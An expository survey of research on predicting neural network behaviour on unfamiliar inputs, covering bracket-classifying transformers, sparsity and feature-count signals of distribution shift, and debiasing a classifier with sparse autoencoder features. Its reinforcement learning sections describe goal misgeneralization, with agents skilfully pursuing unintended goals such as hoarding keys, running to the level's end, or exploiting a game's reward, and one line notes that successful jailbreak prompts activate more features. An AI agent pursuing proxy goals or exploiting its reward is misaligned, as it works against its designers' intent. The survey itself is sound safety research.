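Researchers test whether a structure improves behaviour by comparing networks that have it with networks that don't. To test whether it helps them predict behaviour, they have to examine a network on familiar inputs only, predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and then check the prediction. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be predictive in this sense, as well as falsifiable and reproducible, and that many current claims don't meet these standards.

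### Units tuned to a single class

Earlier work on readable structure mostly asked whether it improves behaviour. Researchers often studied single units that respond to one class of image, and measured this tuning with a class selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

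Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deleted units from image classifiers. Networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy faster than networks that generalized, so the memorizing networks depended more on individual units. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the training loss. Lowering selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by about two points on Tiny ImageNet, while raising it lowered accuracy in every network they tried. In a companion paper the same year, they found that less selective networks were more robust to corrupted images but more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

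Among these small classifiers, those with units that were easier to label generalized slightly worse. This isn't evidence against disentanglement, because a class is not a factor of variation. A unit that tracks hue responds to objects of many classes, so a well disentangled network could have low class selectivity.

### Two rules for judging brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, directly tested whether a network's internals can be used to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every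 training string satisfied both rules or neither. The unfamiliar test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule, so a network that follows the counting rule accepts them all and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

The networks had one to three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. The team also varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. Every network was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The share of unfamiliar strings they rejected ranged from 0% to 100%, and changing only the initial weights or only the data order could move it by more than 90 percentage points.

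Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar strings. If so, tests on familiar strings would not have revealed it.

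The team used each network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule the network would follow. Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, and each head distributes its attention from that marker over the brackets. A bracket is a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at that point. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation. The team called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. The counting rule doesn't require a network to track violations, so a network that tracks them has probably learned the nesting rule.

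This guess was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head was a less reliable sign, since 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had none. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with nearly uniform attention, and so without a hierarchical head.

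Li and colleagues compared this forecast with two others. One came from a random forest trained on five general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The other used only the network's depth, width and weight decay. The table gives each method's AUC for telling nesting networks from the rest.

| Basis of the forecast | Randomly chosen new networks | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
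|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available, the training settings alone gave the best forecast. The random splits also include one-layer networks, which are easy to classify because they never learn the nesting rule or have hierarchical heads. The internals were more useful for a new combination of settings, where the settings alone did hardly better than chance.

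The five statistics predicted behaviour on unfamiliar strings as well as the hierarchical heads did, although none of them refers to nesting, so the forecast didn't depend on the pattern being readable. The readable pattern does have a practical advantage, because a person could have thought of the hierarchical heads from the task alone, whereas the random forest had to learn from networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was already known.

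### A weaker forecast for English questions

For the second task, which was closer to natural language, Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, that had learned to turn statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two rules give different questions, and only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical one. The networks trained only on sentences of the first type.

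Here the predictive head was one in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Those that did made up 85% of all the networks that followed the rule.

These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67% of the time. Predictions based on whether a network had the head would have been right about 72% of the time, a modest improvement. The head is still informative, since only about 40% of the networks without it followed the rule.

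### When a predictive pattern suppresses the rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket networks implement the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all preceding tokens, which erases the attention patterns and leaves the other components unchanged. If the heads implement the rule, this ablation should make the networks accept more of the unfamiliar strings.

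The effect of the ablation depended on the kind of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations when the last bracket is itself a violation, and more to the other brackets when it isn't. Both kinds were about equally associated with the nesting rule. Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings after the ablation, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. The sign-matching pattern had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though it helped predict it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

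Every unfamiliar string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the brackets that are not violations, which may make an invalid string resemble a valid one to later layers. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar data, but they do not settle which.

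The reversal appeared when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecast used their behaviour on familiar ones. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones, so someone who had only familiar data would have misjudged what those heads do under shift.

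Whether a head implements the rule may not matter for predicting a network's behaviour, as long as networks with the head usually follow the rule, but it matters a great deal for repairing the network. An engineer who strengthened the sign-matching pattern to promote nesting would probably discourage it. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed adherence to the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point, so strengthening them might have no effect.

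Ablations on familiar data can also hide a mechanism's importance. Flattening all the attention in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects across networks was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable under shift. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the network can do without the component on unfamiliar ones.

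Showing that a neuron clearly affects a model's output may not be enough to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine an English–Spanish translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Deleting the neuron would confirm that it affects the translation, but wouldn't show whether it would make the model translate a female doctor as a man. The same ambiguity arises between colour and position for a network trained on red cubes on the left and blue cubes on the right.

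Causal evidence can still improve a forecast. Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors under simulated shifts better than features without one. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it could fail, and confirmed the prediction with an input built like a visual illusion. Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction about nested lists.

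Predicting a model's behaviour from its mechanism requires a detailed account of how that model works. Li and colleagues' method doesn't need such an account, but it does need many comparable models, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier model. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger networks.

### Fewer active dimensions

For a single large language model, detecting that an input is unfamiliar may be more realistic than predicting the response. Two studies from 2026 report internal signs of unfamiliar input that appear to conflict, with one finding that activity becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions and the other that more features become active.

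Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined the final layer's output at the last token of the prompt, the vector $h$ from which the model predicts the next token. Their main measure is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in its largest coordinates:

$$S_k(h)=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_k}h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2},$$

where $T_k$ contains the largest 5% or 10% of the coordinates by absolute value. "Sparse" here means concentrated, because the remaining coordinates are rarely exactly zero.

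One study made inputs harder in four ways: using more advanced mathematics problems, adding wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplying text that contradicted what the model had learned, and lengthening the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. In models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, harder inputs produced more concentrated vectors on average.

The trend is too weak to predict much about a single prompt. On problems from the DeepMath-103K dataset, the correlation between difficulty and concentration was 0.27 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.13 for one with 3 billion, so difficulty accounts for about 7% and 2% of the variation in concentration, respectively.

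Difficulty is also different from distribution shift, because a hard competition problem may closely resemble problems in the training data. Adding options or context makes a prompt longer as well as harder, and length alone could affect the measure.

To control what was familiar, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts linked by logical rules. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion weights, the top 5% of coordinates held 29.6% of the squared length for memorized facts and 30.1% for the hardest inferences. Smaller models showed no clear trend. The hardest inferences used short rules and were hard mainly because several answers often fitted the rules, so even the small difference in the largest model may reflect ambiguity more than unfamiliarity.

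The training curves may explain why familiar inputs have less concentrated vectors. On a fixed set of training examples, the top 5% share rose from about 28% to 32% while the model learned the task, then fell back to about 28% while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues infer that training first selects a few useful features and later spreads familiar inputs over more dimensions. Inputs unlike the training data would not be spread out in this way.

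### More active features

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, the researchers counted how many different sparse-autoencoder features became active anywhere in a text. Their cleanest test used a small GPT-2 that read one character at a time and was trained on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in layer 6 of 8.

They also added typos to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. The number of active features in layer 19 of 32 rose with the number of typos. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words contained a typo. The typos caused both changes, so this result doesn't show that the extra features caused the errors.

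The count doesn't establish that the extra features are spurious either, though the paper calls them that. Some may correctly represent the misspellings. Others may come from the autoencoder, which in the GPT-2 test had also been trained only on clean text. Smith and colleagues found that an autoencoder can lose or distort information mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, the researchers combined the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the strength of its active features into one score, giving rare features more weight. The score averaged 528 for clean stories and 569 for the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so a single score would often be inconclusive.

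To test whether making the features more normal would restore performance, researchers fine-tuned Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts moved towards the average for clean versions of the same passages. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text. Most of the gain was therefore not specific to the unfamiliar inputs.

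Jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, are another unusual kind of input. Successful ones activated more features at the last token than failed ones.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Jin and colleagues | *At the Edge of Understanding* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Concentration in the largest coordinates | Number of active autoencoder features |
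| Position | Last token | Whole text, or last token for jailbreak prompts |
| Layer | Final | 6 of 8 in GPT-2, 19 of 32 in Llama |
| Inputs | Harder problems, more options, contradictory or longer contexts | Typos, speech transcripts and jailbreak prompts |
| Result | More concentrated | More features |

Few large coordinates and many active features are compatible. Suppose activations have four dimensions and the dictionary contains these directions:

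$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The vector $(2,0,0,0)$ has one non-zero coordinate but is the sum of all four directions, while $(1,1,1,1)$ has four non-zero coordinates but needs only one direction, at strength 2. A change from $(1,1,1,1)$ to $(2,0,0,0)$ would therefore count as an increase in sparsity in one study and a decrease in the other.

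Typos may cause different words to activate different features, which raises the number of distinct features active across a whole text even if each token activates as few as before.

The choice of layer also matters. When Jin and colleagues repeated their measurements at layer 8 of the 1.5-billion-weight model, the trend weakened and reversed, with harder problems producing slightly less concentrated vectors. Long contexts also had little effect on the intermediate layers of the models they tested. Their result is specific to the end of the network, whereas the feature counts come from earlier layers. The findings do not contradict each other, but showing how they are related would require measuring both quantities on the same inputs and layers.

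At best, the two signals show that an input is unusual, but they don't predict what the model will do. The attention heads in the bracket networks allowed a more specific prediction, because they indicated which of two known rules a network would apply.

### The same image from two different networks

The bracket networks gave nearly identical answers in training and very different ones afterwards. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that correct outputs may often conceal poor internal organization. Under their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained by gradient descent towards a fixed objective tend to split one concept into several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and to mix mechanisms that should be independent, so that changing one behaviour disturbs another (entanglement).

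The demonstration uses networks that each draw a single image. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolved such networks by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting, without a fixed target, and one line of descent produced an image of a skull.

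Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the image, and the two skulls look identical.

Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so it too can be viewed as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

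The two networks differed just as much when Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to show, but they describe them as broadly representative and published the full set. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

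The trained network might contain the same orderly factors in rotated coordinates, as in the Gaussian example behind the impossibility theorem. To check this, the team also varied the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not.

The experiment shows that two networks with the same outputs can respond very differently to changes in their weights, but it doesn't establish why. The evolved network started small and grew, people selected its ancestors, and symmetry appeared in its ancestry long before the skull did. It also originally produced the target image, which favours it in the comparison. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced much larger networks than the originals.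 They take this as a hint that the fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

The demonstration does not test the claim about generalization. It changes weights rather than inputs, and the trained network learned from every pixel in the image, so no input was unfamiliar to it. Kumar and colleagues say only that generalization may suffer, especially where training data are scarce. One could test this by training both networks further on the left half of an altered skull, then checking whether the right half changes to match. If the evolved network's symmetry helps it generalize, it should do better than the trained network.

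Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they point out that it may have learned from more examples while its internal representations stayed fractured.

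On that reading, wrong answers support the hypothesis but right answers don't count against it, so behaviour alone can't meet the standard of falsifiability that Lee and colleagues set. A measure of fracture in a network's internals could meet it. Researchers could score many networks on familiar inputs, as Li and colleagues did with attention heads, and check whether the more fractured ones fail more often on unfamiliar inputs.

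## Agents, wrong goals and the use of readable structure for repair

An agent that follows the wrong rule can carry out a long series of skilful actions towards the wrong end, whereas a classifier would only give a wrong answer. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a policy, the network that chooses actions, to increase a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal nobody intended.

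### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

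These agents stayed competent but no longer pursued the intended goal, so the researchers counted them separately from agents that lost competence by dying or getting stuck. The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident, while a competent one can use its abilities to reach very bad states.

Other games produced the same kind of failure:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
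|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

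In the second maze, the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but the reward in training fitted "yellow things" equally well. The agent arguably did nothing wrong by following colour rather than shape.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. It asks whether a sequence of states and actions, $\tau$, looks more like the work of an agent pursuing some reward or of a device following a fixed rule:

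$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible rewards, $d$ over possible devices, and $\eta$ gives their prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The researchers tested this definition on artificial paths through a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which makes the agent far more likely. For a mostly random path, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

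*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check, scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal as well as the right one. A low score on the right goal alone could just mean that the agent can no longer play the game. In the paper's version of keys and chests, the levels that separate the two goals have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

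### Why the code leaves the goal open

Suppose the policy receives a perfectly disentangled code $(c,\ e)$, where $c$ is the position of the coin and $e$ the position of the end of the level. Suppose also that it steers towards the point

$$t=\alpha c+\beta e.$$

In training $c=e$, so any weights with $\alpha+\beta=1$ lead the agent to the coin. A ridge penalty selects $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$, which in a test level sends the agent halfway between the coin and the end. An L1 penalty doesn't distinguish between the non-negative pairs that fit, because $|\alpha|+|\beta|=1$ for all of them. Allowing only one non-zero weight still leaves "go to the coin" and "go to the end" tied. The code contains everything the agent needs for the right goal, but separating the two positions gives no reason to prefer that goal.

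Training on levels where the coin is somewhere else does favor $\beta=0$, because any other policy with $\alpha+\beta=1$ misses the coin by $\beta(e-c)$. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that more randomization reduced it further.

However, a few counterexamples are not always enough. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in the corner of the maze, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. By then the wrong goal was measurably worse in training, but it was presumably still easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that rely on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests.

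The toy policy also oversimplifies the CoinRun agents, which have two outputs: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic's estimate rose near the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present, which suggests a goal such as "reach the wall". But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned "move right", a goal that requires neither $c$ nor $e$.

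*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice among such goals as a forecasting problem, predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each agent in over 250 environments. Its forecasts start from the training history, whereas Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make forecasts for bracket networks.

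### 11,520 robot policies

The CoinRun agents learned from pixels, and nobody varied the structure of their representations, so the results don't show whether disentangled ones would have helped. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) is the largest experiment that varied this structure. It uses the robot finger and cube from the earlier study of predicting factors.

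The team trained 240 encoders with ten-dimensional codes, half of them beta-VAEs and half Ada-GVAEs, and froze them. Policies then learned to touch the cube or to push it to a target. Each policy received the encoder's code and the exact angles and velocities of the finger's joints. The team trained 20 reaching policies on each encoder and ten pushing policies on each of 96 encoders, then repeated the training with an L1 penalty on the policy's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies.

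The policies were trained with four cube colours and tested with others under both OOD1 and OOD2. For reaching, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with reward, but only under OOD1.

The correlation disappeared once the researchers adjusted for informativeness. They predicted each policy's success from the five encoders with the most similar informativeness, then checked whether disentanglement correlated with the prediction errors. Among about equally informative codes, the more disentangled ones gave no visible advantage. But if disentanglement makes codes more informative, this adjustment would hide that benefit.

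The L1 penalty was meant to make the test of disentanglement fairer, since an ordinary neural network has no built-in bias toward separate coordinates. The penalty generally improved reward under both kinds of shift, with little loss of performance in training. But it also helped policies that used entangled codes, and there was no clear link with disentanglement.

This seems to conflict with Lachapelle and colleagues' theory, in which sparse readouts do better on separated factors, but that advantage was largest with 100 factors and few examples. The robot policies had ten coordinates and 400,000 steps of practice at reaching, which is probably enough to learn to undo the mixing. The penalty also applied only to the first of several layers, and later layers can recombine that layer's outputs.

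A measurement that takes much less computation forecast the policies' performance better. The team trained small networks to predict the factors from each code, then measured their error under the same kind of shift the policy would face. This error forecast reward well under OOD1 and even better under OOD2, mainly because of how well the networks predicted the cube's position and rotation. Accuracy on familiar images helped to forecast reward under OOD1 but not OOD2. Learning to reach takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training these networks, so it makes sense to test the encoder first. The test needs some labelled images from the shifted conditions, which someone preparing for an unforeseen shift would not have.

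The forecast also worked on the real robot. The researchers chose 50 reaching policies whose encoders had done well on photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes. After training only in simulation, about 80% of the policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

These results concern competence more than goals. The stage contains only one object, and during training its colour carried no information about where to go. When a policy fails with a blue cube, it probably can no longer locate the cube. An experiment closer to CoinRun would put two objects on the stage, together during training and apart during the test. For the reason given above, disentanglement alone is unlikely to make the policy choose the right one.

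### Diverse levels and readable features

Interpretability researchers had examined CoinRun agents before the coin experiments, and in 2020 they proposed the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network develops features people can interpret, at a given level of abstraction, if and only if its training data are diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects but uses only a handful of visual patterns. The researchers found interpretable features for objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws in one middle layer, but could interpret much less in the layers before and after it.

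To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and had a sensible effect on the network's estimate of success. For example, a feature that detects a background object should have no effect.

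Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels. The two networks trained on 100 levels completed an average of 63% of new levels, and the two trained on 100,000 completed an average of 99%. The average share of features rated interpretable rose from 20% to 84%.

The two quantities did not always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on new levels rose from 63% to 74%, while the interpretable share fell from 20% to 14%. The ratings were noisy (for one network with 100 levels, the two researchers gave 52.5% and 8.75%), and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

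I don't read this as evidence that readable features make an agent generalize. The experiment changed only the number of levels, so diverse data could have caused both the readability and the generalization. The researchers explain the result by saying that diversity forces a network to learn features that work on new levels, and that these are the features people can recognize. Isolating the effect of readability would require changing it while holding the levels fixed. Leavitt and Morcos did something similar in image classifiers and found that making units more selective for a single class lowered accuracy.

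Training levels also have to vary in the right ways. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, the same number that gave the most generalization in the 2020 experiment. Those levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

A readable coin feature would not have given reliable warning. The 2020 network had one, and it usually raised the estimate of success, as one would hope. But the researchers pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total in training, but a coin without a wall would raise the estimate by 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second.

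### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Researchers can build an agent so that every decision passes through readable features, instead of searching for such features in a finished network. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose entries stand for properties that people named in advance. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari-playing agents with two such layers. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree so that a person can follow each choice.

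In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. The tree for one agent showed that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game's opponent is programmed to follow the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue.

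The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of their agent and of an ordinary deep network trained on pixels both fell to the level of random play. Maps of which pixels mattered to the deep network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, but such maps can't distinguish an agent that watches the opponent to beat it from one that uses the opponent to locate the ball.

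To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the agent without this guidance and 16.4 for the deep network.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the original problem as goal misalignment. It is a doubtful case under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because an agent that plays at random when the opponent disappears has lost its competence. The agent seems to have had a bad way of locating the ball rather than a different aim. The same doubt applies to a decision-tree policy in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner, with lava always in the same place. Reading the tree was enough to see that the policy had not learned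 the general task, and tests with other layouts confirmed this, but it failed by getting stuck, not by pursuing a different goal. In both cases a person could identify the flaw from the tree before seeing it in behaviour, which is useful whether or not the flaw counts as goal misalignment.

Editing concepts doesn't solve the problem in Kangaroo, another of the games. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The fault is in the reward, since the agent is maximizing it as specified. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, the agent completed the level.

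The method depends on people supplying the right concepts. The experiments took the objects from the games' memory, which gives nearly perfect information. With 5% of objects missed and some noise in object positions, neural versions of the agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. A robot in a kitchen has no ready-made list of objects. Deleting a concept works only if the agent can do the task without it.

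### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents with object-based inputs cope better with changed games in general. They altered Atari games in ways that should make them easier or equally difficult, so that a harder task couldn't explain a lower score. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played an altered version. Scores rose on 13 of the games, fell slightly on one where extra police cars chase the player, and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

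The scores below are for two kinds of agent that learn from pixels. One is trained with PPO, the method used in the CoinRun experiments, and the other with IMPALA, which has a larger network.

| Game | Change | PPO: original | PPO: changed | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player's character is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
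| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts removed as dangers | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |

The object-based agents, all trained with PPO, were largely unaffected by changes of colour, but their scores dropped a lot on most changes to how the game works. The concept bottleneck agents did best of this group and lost less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games.

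Immunity to colour is nearly built in when a program reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, because repainting a boxer changes nothing that the policy uses. In the terms used for the robot, the encoder has already solved the shift. Stopping the cars changes the positions and speeds themselves, so the policy has to handle values that were absent from training. Schott and colleagues' readouts could extrapolate from the true factors because they only had to copy a number, whereas a policy for crossing a road has to do more than copy its inputs.

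IMPALA's results are evidence against the idea that an object-based input is the main requirement. It learned from pixels, yet it handled the stationary cars and the lazy opponent well. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training procedure may be responsible. However, IMPALA does not solve the problem, because it still lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 games.

We also can't tell from the scores how many of these agents had a wrong goal. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, which is plausible, but an agent may also score zero in Freeway because it is stuck behind a parked car. The score of zero in Kangaroo is more suggestive of a wrong goal. An agent that has learned to earn its points from monkeys has little to do when they no longer pose a threat, so we would expect it to score zero. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure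 what the agents pursued, as the minimax regret study did by counting keys.

### Removing features from a classifier

Pong's designers could list the objects in the game, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to obtain one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features to repair a classifier whose mistake no one could detect from its training data.

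The classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly, the same kind of confound as the coin and the wall. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

The repair, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT, starts by finding the features that matter. For a feature $a$ and a biography $x$, they estimate how much the loss $m$ would change if the feature were set to zero:

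$$\mathrm{IE}(a;x)=m\big(x\mid a=0\big)-m(x).$$

Computing this exactly for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated it from gradients. This left 67 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most and at the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, for example because a feature promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the same biased data.

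| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

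Accuracy for gender should be about 50%, which would mean the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. After retraining, the repaired classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, although none of its training labels separated profession from gender. Retraining did not bring the bias back through the remaining features, though it could have.

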